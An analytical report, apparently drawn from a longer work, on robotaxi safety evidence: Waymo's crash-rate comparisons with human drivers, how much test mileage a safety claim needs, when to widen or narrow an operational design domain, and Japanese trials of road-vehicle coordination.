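Waymo also raises the human benchmark rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is reasonable, because a company under federal orders reports minor injuries that two private drivers might settle between themselves.

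Comparisons can also mislead if they use different units for humans and robotaxis. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo vehicles per mile would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If two drivers collide while swerving round a stalled robotaxi without touching it, the comparison omits their crash.

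Researchers have collected such rules in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. According to Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, its central requirement is that a study align crash outcomes and mileage while accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and the ODD. Under the checklist, studies should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crash rate. A fleet that improves from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves its crash rate, while one that improves from 750,000 to a million cuts its rate by only a quarter.

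A comparison of crash rates on surface streets should exclude freeway miles from both sides, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles to report a separate result for them. If a tenth of its total mileage had been on freeways, with no injuries, its rate on streets would be 0.75 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. That error would be small, but the comparison provides no evidence about the freeway driving that California banned in November 2026.

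### A count from outside the company

The best check on Waymo's figures is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded about a quarter, including those on private property. For the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This judgement is subjective, but it meant they didn't have to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

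Only 159 incidents passed screening, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those cars drove 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 incidents per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes and excluding seven of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries and none of the human drivers' crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would still be 72%.

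In San Francisco the reduction for all reportable crashes was only 35%, based on 25 crashes, with an interval of about 4% to 58%. One likely reason for the low figure is that Californian police data miss many damage-only crashes, which makes human drivers look safer.

The two benchmarks for injury crashes in San Francisco are also far apart. Waymo expects 6.71 per million miles from human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's figure gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is below both benchmarks. It is about 47% below the lower one, which is almost certainly too low for central San Francisco.

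The IIHS study isn't fully independent, since it relies on Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general tension, because the operator has both the best data and an interest in the result. But only a large error in the mileage would matter here. If Waymo had overstated it by 10%, the reduction would be 65% instead of 68%.

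### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data do not rely on police reports. In work by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurance. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

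The later study also compared Waymo with human drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, describes the results against both benchmarks as statistically significant. Newer vehicles with better safety equipment therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims mainly count crashes blamed on the insured driver, so they give less weight to crashes in which another car hit a stopped robotaxi.

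### A different mix of crashes

Jang used a language model to sort operators' crash descriptions into federal crash types, then compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. Comparing crash types doesn't require mileage, so the study can include every operator that reports to NHTSA, but it can't show whether crashes are more or less frequent.

Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, and the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The second finding is less certain because the reports have no separate field for checking how the language model coded these turns.

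Each rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For the automated vehicles it was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times they were hit from behind. Abrupt braking would also lower the ratio, by causing more crashes from behind, but the IIHS rates make this an unlikely explanation for Waymo. Per mile, its cars struck the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were struck from behind 40% less often, although the second figure just misses statistical significance.

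Many of the reported crashes involve very little energy. In 41% of Waymo's collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's delta-V was below 1 mph (1.6 km/h), although Waymo says that nobody can yet reliably estimate the equivalent figure for human drivers. Among the 64 more serious crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was stationary in 28 and moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less in another 12. Jang found the same tendency for all operators. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles.

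The automated car's speed only partly determines how severe a crash is, since a stationary car can still be hit hard. But the injuries also suggest gentler impacts. Three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes (1.6%) were serious, compared with about 5.7% expected at the human rates. On these figures, the fleet crashes less often and its crashes do less harm.

Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which complicates the comparison because fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between automated and human crashes. Empty cars don't explain Waymo's main result, though. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

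### Other operators

Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated for companies other than Waymo, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage from the California Public Utilities Commission for an earlier period and found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. The comparison is only a rough guide because it rested on about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

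Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise. They thought the Cruise car had, or may have, contributed most to nine of them (22%), compared with ten of Waymo's 64 (16%). The difference is too small to mean much. Without Waymo, Jang's rear-end ratio is 0.14, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' vehicles, like Waymo's, may therefore rarely run into the car ahead.

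Cruise is still a useful case because it also operated within an ODD, mostly in the same city, and 88% of its reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. If its crash rate really was higher than Waymo's, a restricted domain of slow streets isn't enough to produce a good safety record.

### Better driver, easier domain or lower speed?

Avoiding bad weather can explain little of Waymo's low crash rate in these mostly dry cities, because only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Even a fleet that never drove in the rain would gain only a few percentage points. The choice of neighbourhoods doesn't seem to help Waymo either, because its cars do much of their driving in dense areas where people crash more often.

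Time of day is harder to adjust for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data Waymo uses are annual averages. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. This may mean that Waymo's cars did more of their driving at night, in which case the benchmark understates how often humans would crash at the same hours. It could also mean that the cars have more trouble in the dark.

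Speed is the most serious gap. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with only 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for another quarter of the human crashes. Waymo's benchmark removes part of this difference by comparing the same parts of a city, but a small area can contain both a 25 mph side street and a 40 mph main road. Even on the same road, a robotaxi that keeps to the limit may be slower than the traffic around it.

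The power model gives a rough estimate of how much of the reduction in crashes lower speeds could explain. With Elvik and colleagues' exponent of 3.9 for injury accidents, driving 10% slower would mean about 34% fewer of them. For speed alone to produce an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 36% slower than human drivers on the same streets, which seems implausible. The estimate is rough because the exponent comes from human traffic, but it suggests that lower speeds could account for a considerable part of the result, though not all of it.

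The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but comparing the software with it doesn't show that the software drives better than an attentive person. Waymo has a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, but it can't turn the model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

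### A comparison that could separate them

Simulation can compare software with a human driver at the same place and time, with the same initial behaviour from the other vehicle. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a set of human crashes contains only situations that people got wrong, so it leaves out those that people handle easily and software may not, such as a lane closed with cones.

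Better benchmarks would also help. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo has begun to break down human crash data by place and time of day, which would account for night driving but not for speed.

A ride-hailing company could go further with an experiment that randomly assigns each trip requested inside the ODD to a human-driven or an automated car. Half of the human drivers would have a limiter that holds them to the automated cars' speeds. Comparing the two human groups would show the effect of speed, and comparing the limited human drivers with the automated cars would show the effect of the driver. Comparing human crash rates inside and outside the ODD would show how easy the domain is.

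The company would have to count each trip under its original assignment, even if the automated car didn't run because of a storm and a person drove instead. Otherwise, the choice of when to operate would again bias the comparison in favor of the automated group. At the rates in Waymo's data, ordinary human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in five million miles and the automated cars would have about three, enough to detect a difference of that size. Serious injuries are too rare to compare in an experiment on this scale.

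### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

Sataua reports a different objection from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Reimer argues that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. He also thinks robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers before expanding.

Waymo replies in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that its operating environment "changed substantially, but the safety performance remained robust". It gives the example of Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 5.4 million miles, and 87% fewer by June, after 8.6 million. Across all cities, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 220 million miles, the same figure as at 170 million and 271 million.

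A cumulative average changes slowly, so it can look steady even when recent performance has changed. But Waymo drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026. For the total to stay at 82%, the reduction in those six months must have been roughly 81 to 83%, if the benchmark per mile stayed about the same. Recent software, in more places, has therefore done about as well as the older versions, which answers Reimer's objection fairly well for ordinary injury crashes.

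The reply doesn't cover a fault that lasts only a few weeks. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in early 2026, its cars drive about 17 million miles a month. If a bad release doubled the injury rate for a month, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Monthly figures would be far more sensitive, because a normal month would have 11 or 12 injury crashes, and 23 would stand out. But they still wouldn't reveal a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone, like the one that led Waymo's cars into freeway roadworks.

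## When is it safe to widen the domain?

Safe road design works because people keep making the same mistakes. They doze off and drift across the centre line, misjudge gaps at junctions and miss red lights, and engineers know from decades of crash records where to expect each mistake. Anyone extending an operational design domain (ODD) to a new city, road type or climate needs comparable knowledge of the mistakes the automated driving system (ADS) makes.

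An ODD makes the consequences of some errors predictable, because the road largely determines which collisions are possible. That is enough to justify a barrier or a speed cap. It is much harder to predict how often the ADS will fail and what will trigger a failure.

### Known and unknown hazards

The main standard for this problem is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers dangers that arise even when a system works as built, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers look for design weaknesses and the triggering conditions that expose them, such as a low sun that hides a traffic light from a working camera.

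The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the system. They look for unknown ones through analysis, exploratory driving and long fleet tests, so that as few as possible remain when the system goes on sale.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. If a hazard is too great, the developer improves a component or restricts the function, then repeats the analysis. Narrowing the ODD is therefore a recognised remedy. The search for hazards also extends beyond the ODD, which makes sense because a car may leave its domain without detecting it. After release, the developer must monitor the fleet and check whether the original risk estimate was right.

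Nobody can count unknown hazards, so the standard requires evidence that the total remaining risk is acceptable. In its example, automatic emergency braking must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that, for Level 3 and above, the standard is vague about how to turn a whole-vehicle target like this into component performance that engineers can verify. A developer could follow the whole process and still not know how reliably a camera has to detect pedestrians.

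### A tail that no list exhausts

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that testing can find enough of the unknown hazards. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles, after which engineers fix every surprise they have seen.

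| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | far more than a million | 1.01 million |

The second car faces a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of events that are each very rare but together cause most of the danger. A billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes improve its safety by 1%.

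Developers can check their own records for a heavy tail of rare surprises. A car without a heavy tail might meet each kind of surprise about ten times, while almost every surprise is new to a car with one. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating what share of future surprises will be new. It is roughly the share of past surprises that belong to a kind seen only once. A company whose incident log consists mostly of one-off events should therefore expect many more new kinds of event, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the share of one-off events in the log.

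In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that rare cases are practically infinite because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, someone with a hand on a stop sign's pole may be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow". He adds that retraining may fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that software trained as one large network is harder to correct, although he calls this speculation.

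The usual reply is that a narrower domain has a shorter tail of rare events. Koopman accepts a version of this, since he thinks robotaxis need remote human assistants except within "highly constrained operational limits". A small domain excludes many surprises that nobody has anticipated, and it makes the remaining ones recur. Suppose a shuttle drives 20,000 km on a 2 km loop with five junctions, and a robotaxi drives the same distance in a city with 5,000 junctions, passing the same number of junctions per kilometre. The shuttle passes each junction 10,000 times, while the robotaxi passes each one ten times on average.

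Even a small domain has an open-ended set of rare situations. People on a campus can fall, wear costumes or carry a stop sign, and a crane may block the route. A campus shuttle's low speed protects people in the cases its engineers missed. This argument is much less reassuring for a service that covers whole metropolitan areas at all hours, and each new city adds more rare situations.

### How many miles a claim needs

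Suppose an event such as a fatal crash happens at random at an average rate r per mile. The probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). If r were higher than about 3/N, this probability would be below 5%, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. So after N event-free miles, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/N. Betschinske and colleagues show that ISO 21448 uses the same formula in its example of how far to drive before release.

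US roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show a rate below 1.2, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. To show a rate below the 2025 figure, it needs about 272 million, almost exactly as many as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. A test that allows one death needs about 395 million miles, and the developer has to choose that version in advance. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a failed test would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. A 2016 study by the research organisation RAND put the necessary distances at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes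 hundreds of billions, according to its abstract, which Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

Mileage must be counted separately for each new road type or climate. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet covers 250 million miles in 14 months. If a tenth of its driving is on freeways, it takes 12 years to cover that distance on freeways, and if 1% is in snow, it takes 120 years to cover it in snow.

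A good overall record can hide a bad one in a rare condition. Suppose a fleet has 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in snow, which is ten times the human average. If snow accounts for 1% of its miles, the combined rate is about 0.42, still well below the human average.

Comparing an automated driver with human drivers takes fewer miles when the events counted are more common. At the human benchmark rates for Waymo's cities, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show a lower injury crash rate than human drivers have, and 14 million miles without a serious injury would show a lower serious injury rate. These distances are practical for a new city. The results support a claim about deaths only if crashes in the new place aren't more severe, as they probably would be on undivided rural roads.

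### Ways to need fewer miles

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the test distance. They found that every one had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Two of the approaches, which break the risk into parts, are particularly useful for deciding how to widen a domain.

The acceptable rate of an error is the acceptable rate of harm divided by the chance that the error leads to harm. Suppose a regulator accepts one pedestrian death per 500 million miles. An impact at 50 km/h kills nearly 30% of pedestrians on the pooled curve, so the acceptable rate of impacts is about one per 150 million miles. To show that its cars meet this rate, a company needs 450 million miles without an impact. At 30 km/h the risk of death is 5%, so the acceptable rate rises to one impact per 25 million miles, and the company needs only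 75 million miles without one. Lowering the speed therefore reduces both the harm and the evidence a company needs.

The second approach separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the ADS handles it badly. Suppose a car encounters a freeway lane closure every 2,000 miles, and the target is at most one wrongful entry per 10 million miles. To meet the target, the car must wrongly enter no more than one closure in 5,000, and 15,000 closures without an error would show that it does. The car would have to drive 30 million miles to encounter that many in ordinary driving, but engineers can send test cars to roadworks or build closures on a track. The result is valid only if those closures resemble the ones the fleet will encounter.

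### Old evidence in a new place

A failure rate is an average over the scenarios a car encounters, so it changes when the mix of scenarios changes. Suppose an ADS fails in 1 in 1,000 difficult scenarios and 1 in 100,000 easy ones. If the share of difficult scenarios rises from 9% to 14%, the overall failure rate rises by half, even though the software hasn't changed.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise reusing all the old evidence or discarding it all. Their method makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with an assessor's beliefs. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without failure can stand in for only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less,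 because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

That example moves from a harder domain to an easier one. Companies usually widen a domain in the other direction, to include snow or faster roads. An assessor can't claim that these conditions are no harder than the old ones, so the old evidence should count for even less.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, from June 2026, approaches the question as an insurer would. It uses 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in four cities, and about 116 million miles estimated from the company's published totals. A standard insurance formula blends each city's own crash rate with the overall rate of 5.59 per million miles:

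estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

The weight Z rises with the miles driven in the city.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

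With these weights, a city needs about 56 million miles of driving before its own record counts for half of the estimate. The crashes include very minor ones, so an estimate for deaths would need far more miles.

For a city with no record, the paper uses data from other cities. It divides cities into cells about 460 metres across and describes each cell by its roads, population, land use and past crashes. A neural network learns which cells resemble each other, and data from the cities most like the new one get the most weight. For Boston, for instance, most of the weight goes to data from San Francisco.

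The predictions are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Denver runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and Miami's runs from 0.05 to 11.3. The medians, between 0.7 and 1.2, are far below the rate in any of the four cities, probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. Including it would raise Denver's median to about 6, close to the existing average.

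The paper also tested its models by predicting each city from the other three. A model with a single rate for all cities did much worse than models that let cities differ, which is good evidence that crash rates do not simply carry over from one city to another. But the model that learned how similar the cities are did no better than one that treated them all as equally alike. It rated Phoenix and Austin as the most similar pair, though they have the lowest and highest crash rates of the four. Part of the gap between their rates may come from the mileage estimate, which splits recent miles among cities by their share of all past miles and so probably assigns too few to a newer market like Austin.

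Detecting an advantage for the learned similarity would take about twelve cities by the paper's calculation, which assumes that the measure is right. Waymo now operates in more cities than that, so a better test may soon be possible. The measure is learned from human drivers' crashes, so it could still miss dangers peculiar to machines, such as roadworks.

Software changes complicate all of these comparisons. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) raised the same objection as Reimer and added that changes in the surroundings can also invalidate earlier experience. Another contributor agreed that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check on overoptimism. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts in full, those miles would not support it under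 realistic assumptions either.

### Widening in stages

California requires companies to widen their operations in steps. They test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV. For light vehicles, each testing phase requires 50,000 test miles. A company that wants to extend its approved domain must drive another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain and update its safety case. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles, which fits the calculation above, since their errors do less harm.

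These distances can reveal only frequent problems. A fault that appears every 5,000 miles will almost certainly show up in 25,000 miles. But average human drivers would have about a 91% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so a test without one provides very little evidence about the risk of injury and no useful evidence about the risk of death.

The safety case therefore has to provide most of the justification for widening the domain. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the testing rules, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. It must cover the safety of the intended function, the subject of ISO 21448, as well as malfunctions, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations.

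For heavy lorries, the California DMV requires 250,000 miles for an extension, of which up to 200,000 may come from other states. It counts out-of-state miles in full up to that limit and ignores any beyond it. This rule is simple to administer but close to the all-or-nothing treatment that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company prepared for snow by driving tens of thousands of miles in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula, testing lost traction on closed courses, and simulating rare storms. Those miles are too few to show that the cars are safe in snow, because even 50,000 miles without a death would leave an upper bound on the death rate 5,000 times the human rate. The case for driving in snow must therefore depend on whether the tests and simulations are realistic, and on the company's rules about when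 to keep its cars off the road.

The company also opens new cities gradually. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). It began admitting the public there in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and announced rides for anyone on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later San Diego was among five areas that together gained nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

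The whole sequence took 16 weeks. If 200 cars had each driven 150 miles a day throughout, they would have covered about 3.4 million miles. That is enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not their rate of serious-injury crashes.

Confidence bootstrapping is one way to choose the size of each step. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as staged deployment in which safe operation so far supports a prediction about a limited future period. In a simple version that treats all crash rates as equally likely at the start, the chance that the next M miles will be crash-free after N crash-free miles is N/(N + M). After a million crash-free miles on a new kind of road, the chance is 91% for the next 100,000 miles but only 9% for the next ten million. A cautious company would therefore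 add a small fraction of the miles it has already driven, then review the results before going further.

### When to narrow it again

Evidence for narrowing a domain can arrive much faster than evidence for widening it. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars will wrongly enter roadworks once in ten million miles, and they do so three times in the first million. If the claim were true, the chance of this would be about one in 6,500. The regulator can conclude that the claim is wrong without waiting for an injury or for millions more miles.

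A single event can be enough to justify restricting the domain if the safety case depended on that event being practically impossible. A fault that returns after a correction can also be enough, as with Waymo's cars in freeway roadworks, because the company has misjudged both the hazard and the remedy. California's draft testing rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. That is a sensible threshold for immediate limits, since mistakenly delaying a restriction may lead to a death, while a temporary restriction means fewer trips.

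Lifting a restriction requires evidence about the situation that caused it. Suppose the cars used to drive into one of every 500 closed lanes they met. At 95% confidence, 1,500 closures without an error would show that the rate has fallen at all, and 15,000 would show that it has fallen at least tenfold. A regulator could ask how many closures the cars have met, because a few months without an error may only mean that they met few.

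## Should roads also be redesigned for automated drivers?

When a vehicle can't drive safely on a road, its operator can exclude that road from the operational design domain (ODD), or the road authority can change the road, as Sweden did for human drivers with roundabouts and cable barriers. Lie and colleagues argue that automated vehicles need such changes too. Without them, the vehicles would have to ensure safety on their own, which on many roads they could do only by driving very slowly. Lie and colleagues want vehicle and road designers to agree on a few clearly defined changes.

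How much has to change depends on how safe the vehicles should be, and Lie and colleagues give several answers. One is a twentieth of today's risk of travelling by car, which they consider comparable to the risk of travelling by train or plane. Another is the risk that regulators accept on railways, which on EU roads would mean fewer than 185 deaths a year, 140 times fewer than in 2018.

Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, on ordinary streets and often at ordinary speeds. This figure rests on only three crashes and doesn't measure the risk to passengers alone, but it weakens the claim that automated vehicles must be very slow to be safe on today's roads. The railway standard would require a reduction of 99.3%. A country that wants to meet it would probably still have to change its roads, because even a faultless car can't stop someone else from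 running into it.

Lie and colleagues also think Vision Zero doesn't need full automation. They estimate that Sweden would have at least 25% fewer road deaths if nobody broke the speed limit, and another 25% fewer if nobody drove under the influence. Cars can already limit their own speed and detect an impaired driver, while emergency braking and lane keeping correct many other errors. Governments might have to require this equipment and make sure drivers leave it on. Many drivers would resist, whereas robotaxi passengers accept a sober driver who keeps to the limit without much thought. Even so, if ordinary cars can become this safe, a road authority needs a good reason to spend its safety budget on changes that help only automated ones.

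### What a road authority can offer

The most visible support is a separate lane. *Vehicle fleet penetrations and ODD coverage of NRA-relevant automation functions* (Aigner, Kulmala and Ulrich, 2019), a study for European road authorities, lists lorries on dedicated lanes, automated buses in bus lanes, and shuttles on their own lanes at up to 40 km/h. An authority can also repaint lane markings more often and mark all its roadworks the same way. TM4CAD (2023), a presentation from a research project that the same authorities funded, adds digital traffic rules and standardised notices of roadworks and disruptions.

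The project's main idea is "distributed ODD awareness". A vehicle has to know whether the conditions of its domain hold, but its own sensors can't measure all of them. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle approaching a fog bank. The vehicle may not be able to measure the fog's thickness, but a roadside weather station can measure it and transmit the result. The automated driving system (ADS) compares this value with its ODD and decides whether to continue. The road authority supplies only the measurement. Under a more centralised model, which Vreeswijk and colleagues say is more common in Japan, a central body also interprets the conditions and helps the vehicle decide.

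Information about conditions ahead is much more useful when it arrives early. Before a trip, the operator can pick another route, wait, or send a vehicle with a wider domain. A vehicle already on its way can still divert or look for a car park. If it gets only a few seconds' warning before the boundary of its domain, it may have to stop in its lane, which is what road authorities fear most. At 80 km/h, a notice about fog two kilometres ahead gives the vehicle 90 seconds to respond, while sensors with a range of 150 metres give it less than seven.

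Vreeswijk and colleagues want vehicles to report where and why they made an emergency stop, so that the road authority can find places where such stops recur and change the markings or layout there. Under Vision Zero, road designers are likewise expected to change a junction where people keep crashing.

So far this is mostly a plan. The project's researchers gave 40 conditions the highest priority, but the developers they surveyed expected to rely on the vehicle's own sensors at first. The project studied bad weather, congestion, roadworks and tunnels, which are only a small part of what vehicles encounter, according to the project's own presentation.

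### Results from Japan

Japan has tested several of these measures on public roads. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) describes Nissan, Subaru and Toyota promoting systems that connect cars to the road as an alternative to relying only on AI in the vehicle.

The best-known trial concerns lorries on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. In *新東名高速道路における自動運転トラックの実証実験を開始* (2025), the transport ministry (MLIT) announced that the left lane of one section would give priority to automated vehicles from 10 pm to 5 am on weekdays. In an early 2026 progress report, *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について*, the ministry found no marked change in traffic, partly because there were so few automated lorries. Signs alone evidently did little to clear the lane. In each hour of the night, the share of heavy vehicles using it was the same as a year earlier or up to three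 percentage points higher. In one case, a vehicle doing less than 70 km/h stayed for more than a minute in front of an automated lorry driving at 80 km/h.

The ministry also tested using roadside sensors to help lorries merge. Lorries accelerate slowly, so they have to time their entry well, but at the start of the merging area they can't yet see the traffic they are about to join. The sensors measured the speed and position of that traffic and sent the data to the lorry. In 20 of 74 merges, the lorry used the data to adjust its timing and joined smoothly, and no vehicle behind it changed lanes to avoid it. Without the data, following vehicles changed lanes to avoid the lorry in 4 of 48 merges (8.3%).

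This is weak evidence, because at a rate of 8.3% there would be about an 18% chance of seeing no such lane change in 20 merges, and those 20 are the ones in which the system worked well. *自動運転トラック向け路車協調システムの開発*, a paper by 中川, 山本 and colleagues from the state institute that developed the system, reports a rate of 4% for merges with support and describes this as much lower than the rate without it. A harder test is planned for the Tohoku Expressway, where lorries have about 200 metres to merge instead of about 500. *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026), an article by a ministry official in DIGITAL X, lists this trial among the policies of June 2026, along with technical standards for roadside systems.

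Sensors at junctions produced a clearer result. Japan drives on the left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming traffic. MLIT compared right turns by automated buses at traffic lights in five cities. Staff on board intervened in 14.5% of 435 runs without roadside sensors and in 3.9% of 558 runs with them. Interventions to slow the bus fell from 28 to three. Typically, the bus had entered the junction without detecting a distant oncoming car. The difference is too large to be chance, but the figures cover interventions, not crashes, and staff may have been slower to step in when they knew the sensors were on.

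Kashiwa achieved something similar by changing its road markings. It moved a stop line back by six metres, marked the bus's path, and narrowed and later removed a hatched area that made the right-turn lane awkward to enter. Interventions at junctions fell from 0.22 per run to 0.11 and then to 0.06. Better software may explain some of this drop, since the trials ran over more than one year. After surveying bus and taxi drivers, the ministry concluded that the changes had also made the junctions safer for ordinary traffic.

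Many Japanese routes depend on low speed instead. Of the 13 places that tested roadside sensors in fiscal 2025, six limited their vehicles to 20 km/h or less, and Kasugai limited its vehicle to 12 km/h. With a half-second reaction time and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a vehicle stops from 12 km/h in about 4 metres and from 40 km/h in about 36, so the slower vehicle doesn't need to see as far ahead. Seeing farther matters more in the five cities in the right-turn comparison, where top speeds were 35 to 50 km/h. This fits Lie and colleagues' argument that vehicles will be slow on roads that authorities don't adapt.

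Few of these vehicles run without staff. Nine places in Japan had permission for Level 4 driving by December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026), earlier tests used small vehicles or kept a driver on board.

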